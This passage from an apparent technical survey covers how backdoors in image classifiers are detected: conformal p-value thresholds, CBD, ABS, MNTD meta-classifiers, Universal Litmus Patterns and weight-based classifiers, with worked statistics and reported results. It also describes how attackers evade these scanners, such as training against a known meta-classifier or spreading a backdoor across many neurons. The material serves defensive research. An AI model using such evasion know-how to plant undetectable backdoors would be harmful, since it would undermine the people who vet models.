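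The two rules can disagree. Suppose a ten-class suspect has norms of 22, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 63 and 66. The median is 55 and the scaled MAD is 7.41, so the first class has an anomaly index of 33 / 7.41 = 4.45, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The defender then scans clean models for the same task and finds these averages for the first two classes, each with a standard deviation of 3:

| Class | Suspect's norm | Anomaly index | Average norm in clean models | Standard deviations below that average |
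|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | 4.45 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Second | 48 | 0.94 | 60 | 4.0 |

The first class is easy to trigger in every model, so its norm of 22 is ordinary. The second class is anomalous because its norm of 48, though unremarkable among the suspect model's norms, is 12 pixels below what clean models need.

A single threshold per model would stop the false alarm on the first class but still miss the second. The smallest norm in a clean model is about 24, so the suspect's smallest norm of 22 would pass. Using the anomaly index as the model's score doesn't help either. If the other eight classes match their clean averages, a typical clean model has an index of about 5.6, higher than the suspect's 4.45.

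If each class is treated separately, any of them can cause a false alarm, so a cutoff of two standard deviations would again flag about 21% of clean ten-class models. The defender can avoid this by taking the largest deviation over all classes as the model's score, computing the same score for clean models, and setting the threshold from those scores.

The baselines are also estimates. If the average of 60 and the standard deviation of 3 come from five clean models, and norms are normally distributed, a clean class will have a norm of 48 or lower about 1% of the time. With ten classes, about one clean model in ten would have a class that low. Using ten reference models reduces this to about one in fifty.

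Per-class baselines help only if the same classes are easy in every training run. If the easy classes change by chance from run to run, the clean norms for a class vary widely, and a low norm in the suspect model is weak evidence of a backdoor.

### The conformal p-value

The defender can set the threshold without assuming any shape for the distribution of clean scores. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of $n$ clean models and $s$ the score of the suspect, with small values suspicious, as for norms. The conformal p-value is

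$$p = \frac{1 + \lvert\{i : s_i \le s\}\rvert}{n + 1}$$

The p-value $p$ is one plus the number of clean models with a score at least as extreme as the suspect's, divided by one plus the total number of clean models scanned. If one of 19 scanned clean models has a smaller norm than the suspect, $p$ is 2/20 = 0.10.

The formula works because a clean suspect produced in the same way as the reference models is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking of scores. Its chance of having the most extreme score is therefore $1/(n+1)$, whatever the distribution of the scores. A defender who raises an alarm whenever $p \le 0.05$ will flag at most 5% of clean models on average.

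The condition is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the suspect in among the clean models must not change the probability of any set of scores. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generating new designs, adds that the scoring function must be independent of the calibration data. A defender who uses per-class baselines should therefore estimate them from one group of clean models and compute the p-value with another. Comparing each model, including the suspect, with all the rest is also valid because it treats every model alike. Exchangeability can easily fail in practice. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) set the threshold of a scanner for language models at the largest score of held-out clean models, and two clean models trained at a different learning rate exceeded it.

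With 19 clean models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. With fewer, the scanner can never raise an alarm at the 5% level, however small the trigger. If the defender instead computes a separate p-value for each class and divides the 5% evenly among them, they need at least 199 clean models to test a ten-class model and 859 to test a 43-class model. This is another reason to reduce the classes to a single score before ranking.

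### How many clean models are enough

The 5% false positive rate is an average over all the reference sets the defender might have trained. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the true rate for a particular set can be much higher. They cite the result that this rate exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level and $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down.

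For 19 clean models and a level of 5%, $\ell$ is 1, and the threshold is the most extreme clean score. The true rate exceeds 10% only if none of the 19 happened to fall among the most extreme tenth of clean models, which has a probability of

$$0.9^{19} = 13.5\%$$

About one defender in seven would therefore unknowingly use a threshold that flags more than 10% of clean models. With 99 clean models and the same level, the threshold is the fifth most extreme score, and the probability of flagging more than 10% of clean models falls to 2.5%.

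Showing that a false positive rate is low takes even more models. If the true rate were 1% or more, 299 clean models would all pass with probability at most $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. A defender who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore needs 299 clean models with no alarms. The same number applies whether the defender tests a preset threshold on fresh models or sets the threshold at the most extreme of the 299 scores. The table gives the numbers for the second procedure.

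| False positive rate | Clean models needed to reach it on average | Clean models needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At an hour of training per model, 299 models take twelve and a half days on one machine, before any scanning.

Using more clean models also moves the threshold further from the mean. If clean scores are normally distributed, the most extreme of 19 lies on average 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 299 about 2.9. A weak backdoor that scores 2.5 standard deviations from the mean would usually be flagged with 19 clean models but missed with 299.

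Bates and colleagues also correct the p-values themselves, so that they are valid at every significance level at once for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. The correction is so large for small sets that, with the setting they recommend, no p-value can get as low as 5% until the defender has about 90 clean models.

### CBD and its guarantee

CBD (certified backdoor detector) applies conformal calibration to a score that needs no trigger inversion. It takes one random picture from each class, makes 1,024 copies of each picture with random noise added, and records the share of those copies that the model assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the pictures, and the largest average is the score, called the local dominant probability.

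Suppose a model has four classes and the noise never changes a label. Each class then gets an average share of 25%, and the score is 0.25, the lowest possible value. Now suppose the fourth class is the target of a backdoor whose trigger changes pictures only slightly. Ordinary pictures then lie close to the region that the backdoor assigns to the target class, and noise pushes some of them into it. If 30% of the noisy copies of pictures from the other three classes end up in the target class, its average share is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1) / 4, and the score rises to 0.475.

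Theory does not determine how high a clean model can score, so the defender has to calibrate the threshold. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, 20 clean classifiers of house-number digits had an average score of 0.445, although the minimum for ten classes is 0.1. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 clean reference models on 5,000 pictures for each of three datasets, and 50 on 10,000 pictures for TinyImageNet. They also used the reference models to choose the noise strength, increasing it until noisy pictures stayed in their original class less than 10% of the time on average.

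Because these models see so little data, some of them get very high scores, which would put the threshold too high. CBD can therefore treat the $m$ highest of the $N$ reference scores as outliers. If $u$ reference models score below the suspect, its p-value is

$$q = 1 - \frac{1 + \min(u,\, N-m)}{N - m + 1}$$

and CBD raises an alarm if $q$ is at most 0.05. Even with $m = 0$, this is slightly smaller than the standard conformal p-value, because it lacks the extra 1 in the numerator and can reach zero. With 100 reference models the omission raises the average false positive rate from 5.0% to 5.9%, but with 19 it would double it from 5% to 10%.

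Discarding outliers raises the false positive rate much more. Xiang and colleagues prove that this rate has an upper bound that follows a Beta distribution, and the table lists the bound's average next to the measured rate. They trained 20 backdoored models per dataset for each of three triggers, which were a sticker, a chessboard pattern and a blended picture. They set the threshold of K-Arm, another scanner based on trigger inversion, to give 5% false alarms on known clean models.

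| Detector | Average of the bound | False alarms, traffic signs | False alarms, house numbers | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Backdoors detected, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | none | 20% | 40% | 20% | 68% |
| K-Arm | none | 5% | 5% | 5% | 83% |
| CBD, no scores discarded | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| CBD, 10 of 100 discarded | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| CBD, 20 of 100 discarded | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 89% |

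All three CBD rows use a nominal level of 5%, but that level doesn't describe the false positive rate when 20 scores are discarded. The 25% measured on CIFAR-10 is what the bound allows. On the other two datasets the rate was zero because the reference models, which had less training, scored higher than properly trained clean models. This violates exchangeability in a way that prevents false alarms but lets more backdoors through. All the false alarm rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 clean models per dataset. If so, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

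When Xiang and colleagues set CBD's threshold with the same knowledge used to set K-Arm's, CBD detected 89% of the backdoors at a 5% false alarm rate. The calibrated version without discarding detected 78%. Both versions use the same score, so the difference comes from not having properly trained clean models.

CBD seems to work with far fewer reference models or much less training data, but its guarantee then becomes weak. With 10 reference models and 2 scores discarded, detection was 88% and the false positive rates were unchanged, but the bound on the false positive rate averaged 27%. With 100 reference models trained on only 100 pictures per class, CBD detected 35% of the sticker attacks on CIFAR-10, and discarding 40 scores instead of 20 raised this to 60%. The bound then averaged 44%, although Xiang and colleagues measured a false positive rate of no more than 5% on any dataset.

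CBD's other guarantee concerns detection. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change the trigger makes to any of the chosen pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Let $\pi$ be the trigger's robustness, the lowest probability among these pictures that a triggered copy still lands in the target class after noise of strength $\sigma$. If $s^*$ is the threshold score from the reference models, CBD is certain to detect the backdoor when

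$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s^*)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The reasoning runs backwards from the triggered picture. Noise around it nearly always gives the target class, and moving a distance $\Delta$ back to the original picture can lower that probability only by a limited amount. If it stays above $s^*$ for every picture, the average does too, and the alarm follows.

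Suppose $\sigma$ is 1.14, the value chosen for CIFAR-10, and the threshold score is 0.6. The guarantee then covers triggers up to a size of 1.59 if the robustness is 0.95, but only up to 0.67 if it is 0.8. A white 4×4 square pasted onto mid-grey pixels has a size of about 3.5 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover it in either case. This fits the results for stickers. With 20 scores discarded, the guarantee covered 15% to 65% of the sticker attacks, depending on the dataset, but at least 85% of the chessboard attacks.

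Xiang and colleagues also tested CBD on 50 backdoored models per dataset whose triggers were faint random patterns with a size of at most 0.75. At the best settings, CBD detected all the backdoored models on traffic signs and house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet. Its guarantee covered 98% of the models on traffic signs, 84% on house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet. The false alarm rates, in the same order, were 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%. A defender would have to find those settings without knowing which models are backdoored.

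A defender cannot check the condition for a suspect model, because it depends on the size and robustness of a trigger that nobody has found. The guarantee covers only attacks that meet the condition, and an attacker can choose one that does not. WaNet, which warps each picture slightly instead of adding a fixed pattern, is such an attack, and Xiang and colleagues concede that CBD does not detect it. They show that taking a majority vote over noisy copies of a picture largely disables WaNet's trigger, but the defender then has to add that step to every prediction.

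### A repaired copy as the only reference

A defender who cannot train any reference models can build one from the suspect model. Calibrated trigger inversion, from *Pick your Poison*, uses the repaired copy described earlier as its reference. For each class, it searches for a pattern that fools the suspect but not the copy, by lowering the sum of the two models' losses. The model's score is the largest score over all classes.

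The score should be the share of test pictures that the pattern makes the suspect model put in the target class, minus the same share for the repaired copy. The last step of the published algorithm instead subtracts the share that the repaired copy still labels correctly. This is presumably a misprint, because it would give a planted trigger a score of about 0 and a natural pattern about 1. That would push the AUCs below one half, and the measured AUCs are all above it.

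Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that a difference between two success rates is easier to interpret than a norm and makes it easier to choose a threshold. They do not fix one, however, and report only how well the score ranks models:

| Attack | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Blended pattern | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Several small patches | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial pattern | 0.68 | 0.55 |
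| Natural reflection | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Warping | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With only three models per setting on ImageNet, a worthless score would rank all the backdoored models above all the clean ones by chance in one comparison out of 20, so an AUC of 1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. On CIFAR-10, with 20 models per setting, the AUC never exceeded 0.76, so no threshold could separate the backdoored models from the clean ones without errors.

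All six attacks only poison the training data. A supplier who trains the model has more control, and Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an attack for that case. It writes the backdoor into a random subset of the weights, which makes the backdoor harder to remove by retraining. A repaired copy that still contains the backdoor is not a clean reference. The AUC against this attack was at most 0.66.

The repaired copy removes some of the differences between classes, but even a clean model has a largest score, and retraining always makes the copy differ from the original. To know whether a difference of 0.3 is suspicious, the defender would have to run the procedure on clean models too.

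### The fixed cutoff in ABS

Liu, Lee and colleagues designed ABS (artificial brain stimulation), a scanner that needs no clean models for the task and uses one cutoff for every model. It changes the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that raise the output of a single class regardless of the picture. For each of the 10 most suspicious neurons, it searches for a trigger and measures how often that trigger forces clean pictures into the class. The search is necessary because a neuron in a clean model can behave the same way if it responds to a strong feature of the class. According to Qiu and colleagues, who found the cutoff in the published code, ABS classifies a model as backdoored if the best trigger works on more than 88% of the pictures.

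A success rate is on the same scale for every image size, which a norm is not, so a fixed cutoff looks more reasonable here. In the original evaluation, on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings with only one clean picture per class. But the scores of clean models depend heavily on the architecture and the data. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean model for each of four combinations and measured the best trigger that ABS found:

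| Data and architecture | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 21.2% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 57.7% | 56.0% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 32.7% | 31.2% |

A score of 60% would be close to normal for the VGG16 model on CIFAR-10 but about seven times the clean score for the ResNet18 model on traffic signs. ABS passes both models at that score, while a threshold taken from clean models of the same kind would flag only the ResNet18 model.

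The last column comes from backdoors designed to spread over many neurons. Qiu and colleagues retrained each clean model on poisoned pictures, but allowed no weight to move by more than 0.01. The triggers worked on more than 99% of pictures, and ABS missed all four backdoors. Better thresholds would not have helped, because two of the four backdoored models scored below their clean counterparts and the other two scored at most about one percentage point higher.

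ABS also missed ordinary sticker backdoors when 11% of the training pictures carried the trigger, although the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Its scores at poisoning rates of 11% and 1.5% were close to those of clean models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only heavy poisoning, such as 50%, concentrates a backdoor in a few neurons. With clean reference models, the defender would have seen this similarity, but reference models cannot separate backdoored models from clean ones when the scanner scores them alike.

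## Meta-classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models

Most of the scanners described so far use a score that their designers chose, such as the trigger norm, and need reference models only to set the threshold. A defender who has both clean and backdoored reference models can learn the score as well by training a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes a model as input and predicts whether it is backdoored.

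Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), a different group from those behind BTI-DBF and BAN, describe an early and influential meta-classifier called MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. The defender can send pictures to the suspect model and read its outputs, but does not need its weights or gradients. The defender knows nothing about the attack and has only a few clean pictures, which in the experiments amounted to 2% of the training data, or 1,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

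### Jumbo learning

The clean reference models, which Xu and colleagues call shadow models, all learn from the same small set of clean pictures and differ in their random initial weights. The backdoored ones are harder to make because the defender does not know what the attacker's trigger looks like. Xu and colleagues therefore draw a new attack at random for each backdoored reference model, a procedure they call jumbo learning. Every attack follows the same formula, which turns a picture $x$ into a triggered picture $x'$ with the label $y_t$:

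$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\,x\big)$$

The mask $m$ and the pattern $t$ work as in trigger inversion, except that every mask value is either 0 or 1. The transparency $\alpha$ sets how much of the original picture shows through. A white trigger (1.0) over a mid-grey pixel (0.5) gives 1.0 at a transparency of 0 and 0.55 at a transparency of 0.9.

For the two image tasks, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the defender samples the settings as follows.

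| Setting | Sampled values |
|---|---|
| Mask | the whole picture in 20% of cases, otherwise a square of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels in a random place |
| Pattern | a random value between 0 and 1 for every pixel |
| Transparency, whole picture | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Transparency, square | 0 in a quarter of cases, otherwise 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Target class | any of the ten, with equal probability |
| Poisoning share | 5% to 50% |

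The trigger is therefore a faint pattern over the whole picture in about 20% of the backdoored reference models, an opaque square in 20% and a semi-transparent square in 60%. To train one of these models, the defender copies the chosen share of the clean pictures, adds the trigger to the copies, relabels them and adds them to the training set. At a poisoning share of 50%, a third of the resulting set carries the trigger.

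### Ten queries that represent a model

A meta-classifier needs a fixed list of numbers for each model. MNTD gets this list by feeding the model ten input images, called queries, and joining the outputs end to end:

$$R_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\ \Vert\ f_i(x_2)\ \Vert\ \dots\ \Vert\ f_i(x_{10})\,\big]$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th reference model, $X$ is the set of queries and $\Vert$ joins two lists. For a model with ten classes, the list has 100 numbers. A neural network with two fully connected layers turns the list into a single score, and a higher score means the model is more likely to be backdoored.

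Random images would make poor queries because a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore optimise the queries together with the weights $\theta$ of the meta-classifier, which they call query tuning:

$$\min_{X,\,\theta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(\text{META}(R_i(X);\theta),\ b_i\big)$$

The label $b_i$ is 1 for a backdoored reference model and 0 for a clean one, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The queries start as random noise. Each step backpropagates the loss through the meta-classifier and the reference models, whose weights stay fixed, to the pixels of the queries. The defender can compute these gradients because they made the reference models. The suspect model only has to classify the ten finished queries.

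Without query tuning, the AUC fell by as much as 30%. The tuned queries for digits contain small local patterns, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small triggers in most of the backdoored reference models.

### Results on known and unforeseen attacks

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models for each task, plus 256 of each kind for validation. The test models came from a simulated attacker who had half of the training data, 25 times as much as the defender. They consisted of 256 clean models, 256 with patch triggers and, on every task except movie reviews, 256 with blended triggers. When sampling attacks for the reference models, the defender excluded the exact ones that the attacker used.

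| AUC | Digits, patch | Digits, blended | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 92.43% | 89.94% | 53.71% | 57.23% |
| MNTD | 99.77% | 99.99% | 91.95% | 95.45% |
| MNTD, clean reference models only | 61.63% | 50% or less | 63.99% | 73.77% |

With 256 models of each kind, chance moves an AUC of 92% by only one or two points, so MNTD clearly ranked these models better than Neural Cleanse did. The size of its lead on CIFAR-10 is less certain to carry over to other models. Neural Cleanse was designed to detect small opaque squares, and it found most sticker backdoors on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but here it ran on small networks that classified only 61% of clean test pictures correctly.

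Unlike the anomaly index, MNTD does not compare classes with one another, so it also works on models with only two classes. Its AUC was at least 98% on a classifier that sorts electricity customers into homes and businesses.

To check whether the meta-classifier had learned only the kinds of attack in its training set, Xu and colleagues tested it on three kinds of backdoor that jumbo learning never produces. In the first, the trigger shifts each prediction to the next class, so a 3 is classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. In the second, the attacker designs a trigger to suit a finished model, then retrains the model on reconstructed pictures without touching the original training data. The third, a latent backdoor, stays inactive until the user adapts the model to a new task.

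| Attack not in the training set | MNTD, digits | MNTD, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse, digits | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class moved to the next | 99.95% | 98.62% | 51.46% | 52.34% |
| Retrained finished model | 99.99% | 98.87% | 50% or less | 53.12% |
| Latent backdoor | 99.07% | 92.78% | 95.02% | 83.79% |

Neural Cleanse fails on the first attack because no single pattern forces every picture into one class. MNTD also detected backdoors that used five larger trigger shapes, such as a heart and a watermark, with AUCs of 97% to 99.9% on digits and 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10.

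These results show that the meta-classifier generalises beyond its training attacks, but every trigger tested is a fixed pattern in fixed pixels. The tests do not include triggers that warp the picture, like WaNet, or that change from picture to picture.

Fewer reference models also work. Xu and colleagues report good results on patch attacks with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models, and the AUC kept rising as they added more.

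### Training on clean models only

The last row of the first results table comes from a version of MNTD that has no backdoored examples. It learns what clean models look like and treats a model that differs from them as suspicious. Its training objective is

$$\min_{X,\,\theta,\,\rho}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ \rho - \text{META}(R_i(X);\theta)\big) - \rho$$

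where $n$ is the number of clean reference models. The last term pushes the boundary $\rho$ up, and the sum penalises every clean model whose score falls below it. The constant $\nu$ sets how heavy that penalty is. A suspect that scores far below the boundary is unlike the clean models.

The method worked well on some tasks, with AUCs of 86% to 87% for a classifier of spoken commands and 94% to almost 100% for the electricity data. On images it was unreliable. Besides the weak results in the table, it was at or below chance for the retrained models on both datasets and for latent backdoors on CIFAR-10. It did reach 99% for latent backdoors on digits. It was also at or below chance for film reviews. Xu and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

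A likely reason is that clean models show how much each output normally varies, but not which outputs a backdoor changes, so tuning queries on them doesn't favor inputs that expose a backdoor. In the digit task, the tuned queries looked like ordinary digits, which backdoored models classify normally. The clean models under test were also trained on 25 times as much data as the reference models, so the method could flag them as anomalous because they were better trained.

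Clean reference models are more useful when the score already reflects what a backdoor does. If the score is the trigger norm, for example, the defender only needs them to find which norms are typical of clean models. A defender who also wants a program to learn the score needs examples of both clean and backdoored models.

### An attacker who knows the meta-classifier

An attacker with a copy of the queries and the meta-classifier can add the meta-classifier's score to the backdoored model's training loss, so that training lowers the score. This always worked against plain MNTD and barely reduced accuracy or trigger success.

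Xu and colleagues respond by giving the meta-classifier fixed random weights and tuning only the queries. The attacker can practise on their own random meta-classifier but does not know the defender's. On the four image tests, this version had AUCs of 84% to 99.5% against ordinary attacks and 76% to 95% against an attacker who practised this way. The defender can reuse the reference models for each new random draw and repeat only the short last stage of training.

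### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) use a similar design in *Universal Litmus Patterns*. They optimise up to ten input images together with a classifier that reads the joined outputs and, with a single layer, is simpler than MNTD's. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the patterns smooth. During training, they also switch off random neurons in the reference models, hoping to make the patterns work on other architectures.

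Kolouri and colleagues' reference models are much better than MNTD's, because they used the full datasets and trained about 2,000 networks for most of them, with what they report as near state-of-the-art accuracy. Each backdoor makes a network classify pictures from one source class as one target class. They made 20 triggers and used ten for the training models and the other ten for the test models.

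| AUC | One pattern | Five patterns | Ten patterns | Ten random images | Modified Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like network | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like network | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 | not run |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.54 | not run |

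Random images were almost useless outside the digit task, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that query tuning matters. The last column is for a modified version of Wang and colleagues' scanner. Kolouri and colleagues assumed that the trigger's size was known, dropped the norm from the search and scored each model by how easily one class could be forced into another.

The patterns also detected weak backdoors. Their AUC stayed above 0.95 when the training data had only one poisoned digit for every 100 clean ones, while the AUC of the random images fell to about 0.6. Changing the trigger size lowered the patterns' AUC more. Patterns trained on 7×7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on traffic-sign models with 5×5 triggers, and patterns trained on 5×5 triggers had an AUC of 0.80 on models with 7×7 triggers.

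### Reading the weights directly

A defender with the model's files can skip the queries and give the meta-classifier the weights themselves. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, do this with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. They flatten all the weights of model $i$ into one long vector $T^i$, and the estimated probability of a backdoor is

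$$\hat y^i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W^\top T^i + b)}}$$

where training chooses one coefficient in $W$ for each weight, and a constant $b$.

A network can have tens of millions of weights or more, far more than the number of labelled models. Huster and colleagues therefore first keep the 25 weight tensors (the arrays of weights that make up the layers) that work best on held-out models. From these they keep the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from backdoored models. They rank each weight by how far its AUC is from 0.5, since a weight that is always lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is always higher.

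Selecting from so many weights can easily pick up noise. With 25 clean and 25 backdoored models and 10 million independent weights unrelated to backdoors, the best 1,000 weights would have AUCs above 0.82 or below 0.18 by chance. The classifier's accuracy on its own training models is therefore weak evidence that it works, and it has to be tested on new models. Huster and colleagues found that it generally needs about 50 training models of the same architecture.

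The order of the weights causes another problem. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but moves their weights to other positions in the vector. The 5,000th weight therefore has no common meaning in two networks trained from different random starting points. Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the values within each tensor. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7), so a value's position now shows its rank instead of its connection.

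On models from a 2022 competition, which all started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. On TrojAI image classifiers that started from a shared pretrained network, where the positions already match, sorting lowered the AUCs from between 0.96 and 1.0 to between 0.80 and 0.94. For such models, subtracting the weights of the shared network and looking only at what changed helps more.

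The linear classifier's output does not show how backdoored models differ from clean ones. Huster and colleagues expected backdoored models to have larger weights, because they must react strongly to a small trigger, but average weight size separated the two groups no better than chance. A more flexible classifier that used the size of every tensor was right on 64% of held-out models, so the sizes do carry some information about backdoors, though not as the expected overall increase. Reese and colleagues describe the linear method as one of the detectors that came out of the TrojAI programme.

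They also tested whether the method recognises only triggers like those it has seen. They trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark, then trained the method on one trigger and tested it on the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it.

### Successors from 2026

An older method examines only the last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found that the weights of the target class often differ visibly from those of the other classes. Their method compares classes within one model, so it needs no labelled models.

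Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain the effect with the gradient. Let $w_t$ be the last-layer weights of the target class, $f(\hat x)$ the internal features of a triggered picture and $p_t$ the probability the model gives to the target class. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\,f(\hat x)$$

Because $p_t$ is below 1, every training step on such a picture adds a multiple of its features to $w_t$. The class's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its score, grows in the same way. Yu and colleagues show that the result varies with the architecture and the attack. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, training barely raised the target class's weights but gave it the largest bias, so a detector that uses only the average weight would miss the backdoor.

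DFBScanner therefore computes up to 62 indicators for every class, such as the average weight, the bias and how closely the class's weights align in direction with those of the other classes. It averages the selected indicators into one score per class. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the suspect model's class scores with the average scores for each class in clean models, and raises an alarm if the similarity is too low. Like the per-class baselines described earlier, this comparison accounts for classes that are unusual in every clean model.

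The labelled models determine which indicators count and where the threshold lies. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. The best version of DFBScanner has separate settings for each of 18 combinations of dataset and architecture, which leaves about nine clean models per combination. Yu and colleagues also found that the fixed thresholds of older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, were no longer the best when the dataset or architecture changed.

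The main reported result is a detection rate of 97.17% with a false positive rate of 0.95% (2 of 210 clean models). On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was 97.22%, but the false positive rate was 4.19% (16 clean models). The 4.19% rate is the better estimate of false positives. Of the 16 false alarms, 15 came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. A scan takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

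*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses a more elaborate meta-classifier, a neural network that treats the suspect model's weights as a graph. The paper reports almost perfect separation of clean ResNet-18 models from models with sticker, blended and WaNet backdoors. The WaNet result is notable because CBD cannot detect that warping attack. But the meta-classifier was trained on examples of each attack, so the test does not show how well it would detect a new one.

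In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) object that most weight-reading detectors are trained and tested on the same type of attack. They test their own detector on unseen attacks and datasets, but it is for small add-on weights that adapt an existing model, not for whole image classifiers.

### Why not train one's own model?

It takes about 12 seconds to train one of MNTD's reference models for digits and 125 seconds to train the meta-classifier. The total is

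$$4{,}096 \times 12 + 125 = 49{,}277 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 14 hours on one graphics card, for very small networks. Qiu and colleagues object that a user could train the model they want in far less time.

As with CBD, the reply is that the defender lacks data, not computing time. The reference models don't need to be as accurate as the attacker's, and MNTD's are not. Its clean reference models classify 39% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models, and 95% of digits, compared with 98%. In Qiu and colleagues' reproduction, the triggers in the backdoored reference models worked on 86% of digits and 82% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the attacker's patch triggers worked on more than 99%. The meta-classifier still ranked the attacker's models well. A defender with 1,000 pictures can therefore build a detector for a model that they could not have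 trained.

The argument does not apply to Universal Litmus Patterns, because Kolouri and colleagues trained their reference models on the full datasets. Their method makes more sense for an organisation that checks many suppliers, which is the use they propose.

Such an organisation can also make up the time spent on preparation. MNTD checks a digit model in 2.6 milliseconds, whereas Neural Cleanse takes 57 seconds, so MNTD makes up its 14 hours of preparation after about 860 models. With 256 reference models instead of 4,096, it needs to check only about 56. Every new task needs its own reference models, however, so a defender who checks only one model per task never makes up the time.

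The reply is also weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. The experiment compares poor models with very poor ones, since an accuracy of 61% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 92% to 95% that Qiu and colleagues got from larger networks. A buyer would want a well-trained model, and Qiu and colleagues found that on such models MNTD's ranking fell to about chance and they could not set a usable threshold for a single model.

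## When the reference models differ from the model under test

Conformal thresholds and meta-classifiers both rely on the supplier having made the suspect model in the same way as the defender made the reference models. In conformal methods this is the exchangeability condition, without which the guarantee on the false positive rate does not hold. A meta-classifier needs the same match because the reference models are its only examples of how clean and backdoored models differ. In practice, the defender may have to guess the architecture, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

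A mismatch that shifts the scores of clean and backdoored models by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged but puts the threshold in the wrong place. If the shifts differ, the ranking can also be wrong. Qiu and colleagues found both problems when they re-examined MNTD, a meta-classifier that classifies a model from its outputs on ten tuned queries.

### A threshold that flags nearly every model

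MNTD's published code sets the threshold at the median score of the models under test. This works in a benchmark where half the models are backdoored, because the median then falls between the two groups. A buyer with only one model can't use this threshold, because the median is that model's own score. In a batch of 100 models, five of them backdoored, it would flag about 50.

Qiu and colleagues therefore used the median score of the reference models, which a defender does have. They trained five meta-classifiers per task, as the published code does, and applied each one to 256 clean and 256 backdoored models. The table shows the results for patch triggers.

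| Meta-classifier | Digits: reference threshold | Digits: median of test models | Digits: accuracy | CIFAR-10: reference threshold | CIFAR-10: median of test models | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.69 | 15.70 | 50.0% | −2.64 | 2.98 | 50.0% |
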